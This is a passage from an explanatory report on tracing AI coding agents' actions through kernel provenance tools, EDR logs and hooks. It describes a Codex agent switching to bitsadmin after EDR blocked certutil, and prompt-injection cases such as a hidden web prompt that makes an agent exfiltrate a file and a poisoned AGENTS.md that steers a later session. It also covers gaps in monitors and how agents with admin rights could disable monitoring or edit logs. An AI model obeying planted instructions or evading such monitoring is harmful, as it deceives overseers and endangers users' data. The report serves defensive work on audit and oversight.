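Older credentials are another difficulty. Sweeney, an engineer replying to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains where some services use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. An API key usually identifies an account or application and can't carry a list of actors. The developer's saved token may have the same limitation.

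AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting, which ran from November 14 to 20 in San Francisco. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. Flanagan confirms that the session took place. No minutes or decision seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the proposal will lead to a working group.

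### Privacy

Records that link an agent's actions across services could also let those services track the agent's user. This particularly concerns Flanagan because an agent's requests can reveal what someone wants and why. An airline can already tell that a person is looking for flights, but an agent's instructions could also reveal that the person has a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview they want to hide from their employer.

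Kühlewind and Birkholz recognize that a trace identifier used to connect records for an auditor can also connect them for the services. A list of earlier actors shows each service who else took part. Even a log that stores only a hash, a short code calculated from the content, reveals when an interaction happened.

Flanagan replies that a service can establish an agent's authority without knowing who gave it. For example, a website that sells maps could accept a token that allows one download. The authorization server could give the user a different random identifier at each service, so two services couldn't match their records by comparing `sub` claims. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest similar measures, such as encrypting trace identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them.

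This reply is convincing for deciding access, but to assign responsibility later, someone must be able to connect the identifier to a person. If the authorization server keeps a record of that connection, it may be able to see every service the person's agents use, but if it deletes the record, an investigator may be unable to find out whom the agent was acting for.

Random identifiers also do little when a service already knows its customer, as the developer's web service does. They could still stop the service from matching the developer's activity with other services' records, unless the requests contain identifying details, such as the developer's name and meetings in a status report.

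## Recording which agent caused which system event

A delegated token can identify an agent to a web service, but most of what an agent does on a computer involves no token. It edits files, starts programs and leaves behind things that other programs use later. Tracing these actions to the agent requires records from the computer itself.

Suppose the developer also has a Linux machine and, at 14:00, asks a coding agent there to back up a project folder every day at 15:00. The agent writes a short script, `backup.sh`, schedules it with cron, the Linux program that runs jobs at set times, and exits. At 15:00, cron runs the script, which uses `tar` to pack the folder into an archive. Nothing has gone wrong, but the agent was no longer running when `tar` created the archive. Someone tracing the archive's origin would face the same difficulty as someone investigating a scheduled job that deleted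 the folder.

### What the agent's own log contains

Logging platforms such as Langfuse and LangSmith record an agent's prompts, the model's responses and the tool calls. For the backup, such a log would contain the developer's request, the text of the script and the command that scheduled it. This is the most direct record of why the script exists.

An agent's log covers only the programs that send it events. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that adding logging to an agent doesn't add it to the programs the agent starts. In their test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated script on the same machine later read that file. The tracing tool Langfuse recorded the agent's part but nothing after it. It could have followed the file if every program had passed along a shared identifier, but ordinary tools like cron and `tar` don't do this.

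A log can also include actions that never happened. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, note that a tool call containing a shell command doesn't prove that the command ran. The log contains what the agent's software reported, so an investigator usually also needs the operating system's own records, along with good evidence connecting a particular log entry to a particular system event.

### Why process lineage loses the backup

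The list of running processes at 15:00 would show this chain:

```
systemd → cron → shell → tar
```

`systemd` is the program that starts Linux's background services. The agent doesn't appear in the chain, which would look the same if the developer had written the script and the schedule by hand. The user account doesn't distinguish these cases either, because the job runs under the developer's account, as the agent did.

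The lineage correctly shows that cron started the shell. But the agent influenced the backup through two files, the script and the schedule, and a process lineage doesn't include files.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph does include them. It records processes, files and network connections, with arrows showing which could have influenced which. When a process reads a file, the arrow runs from the file to the process. When it writes a file, the arrow runs the other way. The backup then has a path back to the agent:

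```
agent → shell → backup.sh → shell started by cron → tar → archive
```

An investigator can build this graph backward from the archive by reading the event log from the latest entry to the earliest and adding anything that affected an item already in the graph. `tar` wrote the archive, so it goes in first. Next come the shell that started `tar`, the script that shell read, and the agent's shell, which wrote the script. The investigator leaves out events that happened too late to affect the archive, such as an edit the developer makes to `backup.sh` at 16:00, after the 15:00 backup.

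Researchers first had to find reliable ways to collect these events. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a storage system that automatically saves each file's history, including the program that produced it, the input files and the command line. Early users were surprised to find `/bin/mount`, a program for attaching disks, in the history of a file they had made with a simple sorting command. The link was correct, because the sorting program had used a standard library that read a list of attached disks, which `mount` had updated. But it didn't help anyone who wanted to know where the sorted text came from.

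PASS also couldn't record the history of data that came from outside the system, which Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues call opaque provenance. The model responses an agent receives are usually data of this kind, because they come over the network from a vendor's server.

*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, by Bates, Tian and colleagues, presents Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), a system designed to protect the record from an attacker who deletes entries, adds false ones or looks for actions that the system doesn't record. LPM has more than 170 recording points in the kernel, each just after a permission check, so the record contains only actions that the kernel allowed. LPM blocks any action it can't record. Its overhead was as low as 2.7%.

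Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) report in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* that two of them had helped develop two such systems, PASS and LPM, but gave up maintaining both because Linux kept changing. Their replacement, CamFlow, relies on interfaces Linux already provides and lets an administrator record only what an investigation needs. It also treats each change to a file or process as a new version. If the developer edits `backup.sh` after the first backup, the graph shows which version produced which archive.

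### Dependency explosion

Recording more events creates a new problem, which researchers call dependency explosion. A long-running program reads and writes many things, and a graph that represents the program as a single item has to link each write to every earlier read, because any of those reads could have influenced it.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) gives an example in which a user kept an email program and a web browser open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. One email linked to a malicious file, which the user downloaded and ran. An investigator working backward from the malicious program would reach the browser and then find 225 network connections, any of which could have delivered the file. An investigator who chose the connection closest in time to the download would trace the file to Google.

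Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs and found that all of them had a loop that waits for an event, such as a click or a request, and then handles it. Their system, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit of activity. It also records when one unit passes work to another, as when a browser tab has another part of the browser save a file. This cut the graph for the malicious download from 354 links to 23, and the remaining path led to the right email. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%, but it first had to modify each program and observe it in trial runs.

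BEEP still produced a few gigabytes of logs a day. *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) reduced this to about 13 megabytes by logging less often. When a unit reads a file or receives data, ProTracer tags the unit with the source. It writes a log entry only when the unit changes a file or sends data, and the entry lists the unit's tags. Its overhead averaged under 7% for servers and under 5% for ordinary applications. *MPI* later used annotations in the program to divide it by higher-level task, and reported cleaner graphs and lower overhead than either system.

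An agent also works in a loop, in which the model responds, a tool runs and the result goes back to the model. But dividing an agent's work by turns is less reliable than dividing a browser's work by clicks, because the agent's software usually resends the earlier conversation to the model each turn. A web page the agent read in its first turn can still affect a command in its tenth, so a link between the two may be real, unlike many of the links in the browser graph.

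### AgentSight: matching model traffic to events

A provenance graph of kernel events can connect the backup to the agent's process, but it can't show which request or model response led to it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by recording both the agent's conversation with the model and its effects on the machine. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked them for safety. Some of these programs watch for events such as opening a file. Others read the unencrypted text of the agent's messages to and from the model as it passes through a standard encryption library, so the agent needs no changes.

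AgentSight then matches the two records using three kinds of evidence:

- **Process lineage.** The process descends from the agent.
- **Time.** The event follows a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

All three could work when the agent creates the backup. The model's response contains the name `backup.sh`, and a shell descended from the agent writes a file with that name almost immediately.

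At 15:00 the matching fails. AgentSight discards events from processes outside the agent's process tree to limit the volume of events, and cron's processes are outside that tree. The time window also closed an hour earlier. The file name would still match, but AgentSight has already discarded the event.

Matching system events to agents can be unreliable even while the agent is running, particularly if several agents work in the same folder. *Soei* (2026) reports experiments showing that timing alone can't establish which agent session produced a given version of a file. File names help, but two sessions can edit the same file.

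In one test of AgentSight, a project's instructions sent an agent to a web page where a hidden prompt led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed those to a second language model, which identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues measured overheads of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% on three coding tasks, with three runs each. They did not report how often AgentSight matched an event to the wrong response.

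### Agent-Warden: spreading a mark

Agent-Warden, published in September 2026, doesn't read the agent's conversation. It puts a mark on the agent's process and spreads the mark through the system by four rules:

| Rule | When the mark spreads | In the backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Process to process | A marked process starts a child | The agent's shell becomes marked |
| Process to file | A marked process successfully writes to an ordinary file | `backup.sh` and cron's schedule become marked |
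| File to process | An unmarked process successfully reads a marked file | The shell that cron starts becomes marked when it reads `backup.sh` |
| Child to parent | A marked child process ends | When the backup finishes, cron's process becomes marked if it isn't already |

A process also keeps its mark after loading a different program, and a file keeps its mark after being renamed. In the example, `tar` inherits the mark from its shell and passes it to the archive. The link to the agent remains after the agent exits because the script is marked as well as the agent's process.

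Cui and colleagues also write the rules as an equation. Let *τ* be a row of bits, one for each process and file, where 1 means marked. Each event has a matrix *C* containing a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. After the event:

*τ*(new) = *τ* ∨ (*τ* ⊗ *C*)

Here ⊗ is matrix multiplication with true and false values, and ∨ means "or". Suppose *τ* covers only `backup.sh` and the shell that reads it, in that order. Before the read, only the script is marked, so *τ* is (1, 0). The matrix moves the script's mark to the shell's position, which gives (0, 1), and combining the two vectors with ∨ gives (1, 1).

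The equation can add marks but never remove them, so an overly broad link can spread them too far. Applied literally, the rules mark cron itself, because cron reads the schedule that the agent changed. Every job cron starts afterward inherits the mark, even if it has nothing to do with an agent. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the child-to-parent rule can create false links, but they included it so that a short-lived helper process wouldn't drop out of the agent's history. Because the mark is a single bit, it doesn't distinguish between two agents, so an investigator would have to follow the recorded links back to find the right one.

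Cui and colleagues tested the rules with the renamed file described earlier. They ran the test 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the marks. All 120 runs produced the expected links. This is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but the test used a prepared sequence of actions and didn't count unwanted links.

Monitoring added 0.2% to 3.5% to the running time of a workload that repeatedly started programs and read, wrote and renamed files. The 0.2% figure had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so the true slowdown in that setup could have been close to zero or slightly higher than measured.

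In the test, an independent program read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent had finished. Agent-Warden should also handle a delay of an hour if the machine stays on, but it keeps its file marks in memory. If the developer restarts the machine at 14:30, cron will still run the backup at 15:00, but the mark will be gone. Severe memory shortages can also erase marks. Saving them to disk would solve this with some added overhead, and Cui and colleagues leave that for later work.

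### AgentLoupe: labeling each request

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented around the start of October 2026, combines the other two approaches. It reads the agent's conversation with the model, as AgentSight does, and gives files and processes a label that remains after the agent exits, as Agent-Warden does. The label is a number called a `chain_id` rather than a simple mark, so it can link an event to a particular conversation.

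Suppose the developer's request for a backup receives label 41. The label then travels as follows:

1. AgentLoupe recognizes the request as it leaves for the model and gives label 41 to the part of the agent that sent it.
2. The agent starts a shell, which inherits the label.
3. The shell writes `backup.sh` and the schedule, and AgentLoupe attaches label 41 to both files.
4. At 15:00, cron's shell opens `backup.sh` and receives label 41 from the file.
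5. `tar` inherits the label and passes it to the archive.

If the script also sent the archive over the network, AgentLoupe would attach the label to the connection. An investigator could then look up label 41 and find the developer's request, the model's responses and the backup in one place.

To limit dependency explosion, AgentLoupe gives each new, independent request a new label. If a file has already given the process an older label, AgentLoupe links the two labels instead of merging them. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones and blocks labels from other sessions, but records the attempted transfer.

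These restrictions could also cause mistakes. Suppose the developer later asks the agent to schedule a second job, and that request gets label 52. The schedule file now has label 52, and cron would receive that label when it opens the file and pass it to the shells it starts. When one of those shells opens `backup.sh`, the rule against older labels would block label 41. Under the rules Bao and colleagues describe, the backup could then appear under the request for the second job, with only a link to the right request. Users can also make labels expire, but a short expiry would lose the link to a job that runs once a month.

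In one of two case studies by Bao and colleagues, an attacker had an agent schedule a job that later opened a network connection for remote control. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries and connected the later activity to the conversation in which the agent created the job. The entries covered a chain of five exchanges with the model, and the label identified only the chain, so an investigator would have to read the exchanges to find the one that mattered.

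In the other case, an agent in one session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance on a project. A later session read the file and ran an unwanted command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the second session to the first through the file. This link is especially useful because the second session's own log might include the strange command but not who wrote the instruction behind it.

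A language model reviewed both traces and rated its confidence at 0.95 and 0.90. Two successful cases are too few to tell whether these ratings are well calibrated. Bao and colleagues state that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones.

They did measure its speed, along with AgentSight's, using Claude Code on the same machine. The figures are averages over five runs:

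| Task | Time without monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing labels on | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling code | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

Monitoring can't have made compilation faster, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are probably noise. Passing labels between files and processes accounts for most of AgentLoupe's overhead on the last two tasks. Agent-Warden's figures are lower, but its workload didn't include a language model, so the results aren't directly comparable.

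Older provenance systems can also follow a script from an agent to cron, but Bao and colleagues argue that they have no way to divide up the agent's activity. A whole session appears as one process, so the graph would lead back to the agent but not to the developer's request at 14:00. AgentLoupe's main contribution is tracing activity to the specific request, and the accuracy of this step most needs testing.

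### Missed processes and wrong matches

ExecWeave, from October 2026, is the only one of these recent tools with measured detection rates. It combines an agent's log with records from the operating system. Its basic version works on Linux, macOS and Windows, so unlike the eBPF tools, it could run on the developer's Mac. It finds processes by checking the system at regular intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between checks.

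Wong and Chen measured this on Linux, with 30 trials for each setting:

| Median time the process lasted | Interval between checks | Trials in which ExecWeave detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 |

Many command-line programs finish in a fraction of a second, so a program's absence from periodic snapshots of running processes is weak evidence that it didn't run. eBPF-based tools detect these short-lived programs more reliably because the kernel triggers the tools when an event occurs.

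Missed processes can also lead to false attribution. To match a command in the agent's log to a process, ExecWeave looks for compatible processes within a short period, three seconds by default. If it finds several, it leaves the command unmatched. Wong and Chen consider this safer because a wrong match could attribute one agent's action to another. But a single candidate can also be wrong. In a test where the true process was missing and one similar process remained, ExecWeave could match the command to the wrong process.

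Wong and Chen tested the matching on artificial examples and don't claim that it is more accurate than simpler methods. The matches are labelled as inferred and non-causal, so an investigator at least knows to check them. ExecWeave would miss the scheduled backup because its three-second search ends long before cron runs the script, and its basic version follows only processes descended from the monitored program.

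ExecWeave's basic version was also slow. The median increase in running time was 408.8% on the shortest workload and 62.3% on the longest. Those workloads were full of small file operations and new processes, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model to respond might slow down less.

### From cause to intent

Even if AgentLoupe labels everything correctly and an investigator traces the backup to the developer's request, that doesn't establish that the developer wanted what happened. The developer may have asked for one backup, and the model may have scheduled daily backups on its own. Reading the conversation would probably settle that case.

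If the agent had also read a web page recommending daily backups, a provenance graph, like a transcript, would include both the request and the page without showing which one led to the schedule. AgentSight and AgentLoupe use another language model to judge whether the agent's actions fit its task. That judgment can help an investigator decide where to look, but it is an interpretation of the trace rather than an observation.

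### Trusting the recorder

The reliability of all these records depends on the software that makes them. Cui and colleagues assume that the Linux kernel is trustworthy and that the agent has not gained control of it. Ma and colleagues assume something similar about the kernel for ProTracer. An agent running under an ordinary user account normally can't change an eBPF monitor, so the monitor's record is much stronger evidence than a transcript the agent writes itself. But an agent with administrator rights may be able to stop the monitor or alter its output.

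In AgentLoupe's first case study, the scheduled job belonged to the administrator account, so the agent probably had enough access to interfere with the monitor, although it didn't try. The test therefore shows that AgentLoupe can trace a delayed action, but not that it would work against an agent trying to evade it.

Hardware can help show that nobody has replaced the recording software. Pasquier and colleagues describe how a security chip could store measurements of the kernel and other programs, which another computer could then check. They intended this for uses such as presenting the record in court. These checks can't recover events that the software was never designed to record.

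Each tool has gaps in what it can record. Agent-Warden, for example, doesn't cover network connections or every way that programs can use files and exchange data. AgentSight and AgentLoupe have to attach to the encryption library that the agent uses. A tool could miss an agent's activity by accident, or someone trying to hide that activity could look for these gaps. A missing link between an agent and an event therefore doesn't prove that the agent was uninvolved.

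### Private text and remote services

AgentSight and AgentLoupe record the agent's conversation before encryption or after decryption to capture what the developer asked for. Those messages can contain source code, passwords, personal documents and anything else the agent has read. Both tools also pass traces to a second language model for analysis. If another company runs that model, it could receive private material that it would not have received without the monitoring.

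Agent-Warden avoids collecting this text, but its record can't show what the developer asked for. ExecWeave's connections to agent frameworks store only metadata by default, which is a reasonable compromise when an investigator can get the full conversation elsewhere. Even a graph without message text can reveal private information. In an example from Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues, an employee may read their performance review but shouldn't be able to see from its history which coworkers contributed.

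The records also cover only the monitored machine. If `backup.sh` uploads the archive, AgentLoupe can label the outgoing connection, but it can't record what the receiving service does with the file. The same limit applies to a remote tool server. CamFlow can match network data leaving one machine with data arriving at another, but only if both machines run it, and a commercial web service is unlikely to let a customer monitor its machines this way. An investigator would have to ask the service for its log and match it with the local record, which is much easier if the upload used a token that names the agent.

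## Telling agent activity from user activity in security logs

Kernel labels that follow an agent's files are still experimental, so an analyst usually has only the logs an organization already collects. Suppose the developer's employer monitors the Mac from the calendar example, and an analyst gets an alert that a Python program read calendar files and then connected to the internet. The analyst has to work out whether the developer ran the program, the agent ran it, or someone else was controlling one of them.

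### What endpoint monitoring records

An endpoint is a computer that people work on, such as a laptop. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software looks for suspicious activity there, blocks some of it and sends records to a central log. For the calendar report, those records might include:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Account | The developer's |
| Process | `python3` |
| Parent process | `zsh`, a shell |
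| Command line | `python3 /tmp/report.py` |
| File event | Opened files in the calendar folder |
| Network event | Connected to the web service |

All of these values could be the same if the developer had typed the command. The difference is in the shell's parent process, which is either the agent or the terminal.

*13 million tool calls*, from the search and security software company Elastic, describes an agent's activity as indistinguishable from the developer's in EDR tools, partly because both use the same account. This is true of most single events but slightly overstated overall, because the process lineage often shows an agent. Giving the agent a separate account would make the difference even clearer.

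The records can also be incomplete. When Elastic investigated suspicious activity on a Mac in July 2026, the log lacked the arguments of a command that had exposed a local program to the internet, so Elastic had to reconstruct the probable command.

### Agents that trigger rules meant for attackers

EDR software relies partly on behavioral rules, which look for actions that attackers often take. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines how often AI coding agents triggered such rules on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Sophos, which sells the EDR software involved, counted unique machines, so one busy agent couldn't dominate the results. The examples involve Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

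In Sophos's data, 56.2% of hits on rules that blocked something an agent had started concerned access to credentials, and 28.8% concerned running code. These are shares of blocked activity, so they don't show how much of an agent's work touches credentials or what proportion of agents ever trigger a rule. Sophos doesn't give totals, and the percentages could come from as few as 73 hits or from many more.

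The most common credential rule detects programs that use a Windows function to decrypt passwords and other data saved by a browser. In one case, Claude Code triggered it through GStack, a popular set of add-on skills, while automating a browser session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was correct, since an attacker stealing passwords would do the same thing.

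In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website with `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos blocked the attempt. About ten minutes later, Codex tried several variations and then, within seconds, switched to a second tool, `bitsadmin`, which Sophos also blocked. This kind of switch is now weaker evidence of a human attacker. Analysts used to treat it as a sign that a person was at the keyboard, because a simple malicious script would have failed and stopped.

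Sophos recommends adjusting some detection rules for "known-good agent signatures" and leaving others alone, because the activity they catch is risky no matter who starts it. It doesn't publish a list of rules to relax, but it mentions one it has already changed. That rule was more than five years old and looked for PowerShell commands with unusual text formatting, which agents often use.

According to The Hacker News, Sophos more specifically advises limiting execution rules by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the download site's reputation, while keeping the credential rules strict. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't appear in Sophos's own analysis.

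### Scoring an event by its links to an agent

Process ancestry can help an analyst tell agent activity from user activity. *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026), by the consulting firm Security Risk Advisors, proposes tracing it through endpoint detection and response (EDR) records, which many organizations already have. The firm trusts these records more than an AI vendor's self-reported logs. It demonstrates the method on Claude Cowork, using Microsoft Defender as the EDR product.

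No field in Defender's records identifies an action as an AI's, so SRA adds up points for different kinds of evidence. *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) gives the full scoring system and six searches that apply it. For example, a process named `claude.exe` adds 35 points, and one made by Anthropic adds 30. A clearly identified Cowork process adds 40 more, its direct child adds 25, a grandchild 15 and a great-grandchild 8. The total can't exceed 100.

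A score of 90 or more means the agent acted directly, and 80 is enough with network evidence. Scores from 50 to 79 generally mean "AI-mediated", meaning the agent probably acted through another program. Below 50, the evidence is weak, and anything under 30 counts as background activity.

The middle category exists because Cowork can operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. If it edits a document in Word, the log names Word as the program that changed the file, and Word may not descend from Cowork at all. The scoring system then relies on circumstantial evidence. Suppose Word opens a file ten minutes after Cowork read it:

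| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Cowork used the same file within 30 minutes | 25 |
| Same account and Windows session as Cowork | 15 |
| Within 15 minutes of a clearly identified Cowork process | 12 |
| Total | 52 |

The result is "AI-mediated", and it would be the same if the user had opened the file by hand. After 20 minutes, the last item would earn only 5 points, putting the total at 45, in the weak category. SRA acknowledges that the method can't always tell a person from an agent in such cases and recommends automatic alerts only for the direct categories.

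Employees can also use this uncertainty to avoid blame. SRA worries that they will say "it must have been the AI" after deleting a database or sending an offensive email. An employee who knew the scoring system could do this by having Cowork read a file and then opening it themselves a few minutes later.

The searches also miss delayed effects. The longest time window is 45 minutes, so a job that runs an hour later, like the scheduled backup, would get no points for timing or ancestry. Cowork also does some of its work in a virtual machine, which analysts can't see inside without extra monitoring. Several agent sessions running at once can make the timing ambiguous, and the list of identifying words needs regular updates as Anthropic changes the product.

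The firm chose the points by judgment and hasn't published error rates. A score of 52 therefore doesn't mean a 52% chance that the agent was responsible. The firm sells help with this kind of monitoring, but it published the scoring rules, so an organization can test them on activity whose source it already knows.

### Hooks that record an agent's tool calls

The agent's software can also report each action as it happens. Cursor and Claude Code support hooks, which are programs that the agent's software runs at set points, such as before a shell command or after a file edit. Elastic used Cursor's hooks to monitor its own developers. A script of about 280 lines saves a record of each event, and Elastic's existing monitoring software sends the records to a central database.

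Each record can include the user, machine, agent session, model, command and file path. In about two months after the May rollout, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. The agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands. They also connected to more than 300 tool servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Elastic's earlier list included only the servers that people remembered to mention.

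Unlike a list of installed software, these records can show whether Cursor ran a particular command. In June 2026, Microsoft was previewing a way for Defender to find local AI tools, according to *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026). A list of those tools could show the analyst only that Cursor was on the developer's machine.

If the developer had used Cursor for the calendar report, the hooks should have recorded the agent creating and running the Python script. They wouldn't have recorded the script opening the calendar files, because that isn't a tool call. The EDR log might contain those file events. The analyst could match the hook records to the EDR log by machine, time and command line, though some matches could be wrong, as in any such comparison.

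Hooks can also fail without anyone noticing. Elastic's script never ran from a folder with a space in its path, and Cursor didn't load the hooks until it restarted, so the deployment looked successful while no data arrived. By default, Cursor also continues if a hook crashes, which Elastic accepted because it wanted to observe developers' agents without interrupting them. An action with no hook record may therefore still have been an agent's.

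People can also interfere with the record. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks. Elastic suggests looking for machines that remain active after their hook events stop. A developer can also avoid the hooks that Elastic distributes through its company Cursor account by signing in with a personal account. On a Mac, the user owns the log file and can edit it until the monitoring software sends it, so an agent running under that account could presumably edit it too.

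The record from Elastic's script depends partly on Cursor, which controls when the hook runs and supplies the description of the event. Elastic therefore overstates the script's independence by calling the script "the only honest witness" after something goes wrong. EDR software observes the resulting processes separately.

Elastic also chose not to collect prompts, model responses or file contents. This made the monitoring easier for its engineers to accept, but it also means the records don't show what led an agent to run a command. Elastic's guide promotes a setup built on its own products, but the script is public and writes ordinary text files that other software could read.

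### How often ancestry gives the wrong answer

In an editor like Cursor, the agent's commands and commands the user types in the built-in terminal can both run as descendants of the editor's process. Cursor's agent can also run from the command line without the editor's window, so malware could start it and give it instructions. Descent from Cursor therefore doesn't establish that the agent ran a command, or that the agent was acting for the user.

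The following figures are invented. Suppose a company logs 10,000 commands with Cursor in their ancestry, and 50 of them trigger security alerts:

| Who was behind the command | Commands | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, working for the user | 7,950 | 30 |
| The user, typing in the editor's terminal | 2,000 | 10 |
| The agent, started by malware | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 |

Attributing all the activity to the agent is wrong for the 2,000 commands that users typed (20% of the total) and for 10 of the 50 alerts (also 20%).

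The assumption that "the agent ran it for the user" is also wrong for the malware's commands. The overall error rises only slightly, to 2,050 of 10,000 (20.5%), but the error among alerts doubles to 20 of 50 (40%) because the malware's commands are much more likely to trigger a rule. An analyst who tested the assumption on a random sample of commands would trust it too much for alerts, the cases that matter most.

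Hooks would help with the typed commands, since Cursor runs hooks for its agent's actions. But if they missed 5% of the agent's 8,000 commands, 2,400 commands would have no hook record: the 2,000 that users typed and 400 from agents. An analyst who assumed that users had typed every command without a record would be wrong about one time in six.

Hooks wouldn't identify the malware, because its 50 commands would look like any other agent activity. The analyst would need to look further up the lineage to see what started the agent. An unfamiliar program there would be good evidence that the user hadn't started the agent. If a planted instruction had instead taken over a session the user started, the lineage would look normal.

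The real proportions depend on how people work. If a company's developers type half of these commands themselves, attributing them all to the agent would be wrong half the time. A company could estimate its error rate by asking a few developers to note which commands they type during a week and comparing their notes with the log.

### Why a blanket exemption creates a blind spot

A security team whose agents trigger many false alarms may want to exempt everything that descends from an agent. In the invented example, this would remove 40 alerts about legitimate work, but also all 10 alerts about malware.

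Attackers could then exploit the exemption. If it relied on a file name, they could name their own program `claude.exe`. Checking the program's digital signature would prevent that, but the signature would still be valid if attackers started the genuine agent or planted instructions where it would read them.

Elastic's July 2026 investigation shows how hard it can be to tell agent activity from user activity. On a developer's Mac, shells running under Claude Code sent a username and password to a temporary web address, downloaded spending figures and made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet. They also installed LaunchAgents, which make macOS start programs automatically. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips many permission prompts.

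This activity could have been an attacker using the agent to gain lasting access, or someone building a business dashboard and making it available remotely. Elastic found that the records supported both explanations and did not choose between them. It advises against closing such alerts just because Claude or Cursor appears in the process tree.

Automatic startup, like the scheduled backup, can break the lineage. Sophos reports that a rule blocked Cursor from placing a script in the Windows startup folder. If the team had exempted Cursor from that rule, it would have lost the one event that clearly connected the script to the agent.

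A narrower exemption would apply to one noisy rule, and only under specific conditions. For the Python installer, the team could let a signed copy of Codex download files from a short list of trusted sites into its working folder, but should still record the downloads. Sophos already uses silent rules, which log activity without blocking it, so a team could switch a rule from blocking to silent and keep the evidence.

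Rules about stored credentials and automatic startup are poor candidates for either change. Some of their alerts will be false, but missing a real one could let an attacker steal the organization's passwords or keep lasting access.

### How many organizations say they can trace agents

Surveys suggest that many organizations have trouble telling agent activity from user activity, although the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry group, ran two of the main surveys. Strata Identity paid for the first and helped write its questions (CSA, 2026). *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (CSA, 2026) gives the detailed answers. Aembit paid for the second and also helped write its questions (Baron, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, 2026). Both sponsors sell products for managing identities and access.

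The third survey comes from Illumio, another security vendor. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) and *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) report its results.

| Survey | Respondents | Ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA and Strata, September–October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | Reliably trace agent actions to a human or system | 28% in all environments; 46% in some; 9% not at all; 16% unsure |
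| CSA and Aembit, January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | Distinguish agent actions from human ones | 32% "very clearly" |
| Same survey | Same | Trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator | 25% strongly agree; 44% somewhat agree |
| Illumio, reported October 2026 | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | Fully see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |

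Strata found that 28% of respondents can trace an agent's actions in all their environments and another 46% can in some, for a total of 74%. That is close to the 69% in the Aembit survey who agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions. The 28% may include respondents who can trace actions only to an automated process that started the agent, since Strata's wording is "a human or system."

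Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents to the Aembit survey can't clearly tell the two apart. The full report shows that this figure counts everyone who didn't choose "very clearly", so it may include people who can usually tell. Shared identities and accounts do make it harder, though. In the same survey, 31% said that agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity, and 43% said that agents use shared service accounts.

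Illumio's respondents were also less confident when the question was more precise. While 84% claimed to see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action. Similarly, according to a newer report by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, 40% of organizations struggle to retrace agents' actions (covered in Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*).

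All of these companies benefit if customers think they have a problem. But Surapani and colleagues, who excluded vendor marketing from their review, reached a compatible conclusion. They found few documented deployments in which people could reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person had delegated, and challenge it afterward.

The surveys measure what people believe about their systems, and some of those who answered yes may never have tried to trace an agent. An organization could test itself by having a developer and an agent each perform a dozen known actions on the same machine, then asking an analyst to identify which of them performed each action using only the logs.

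## Assigning responsibility after an agent causes harm

People can agree that an agent was involved in an incident and still disagree about who is responsible. This happened after a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The disruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one region in mainland China.

### Two accounts of the disruption

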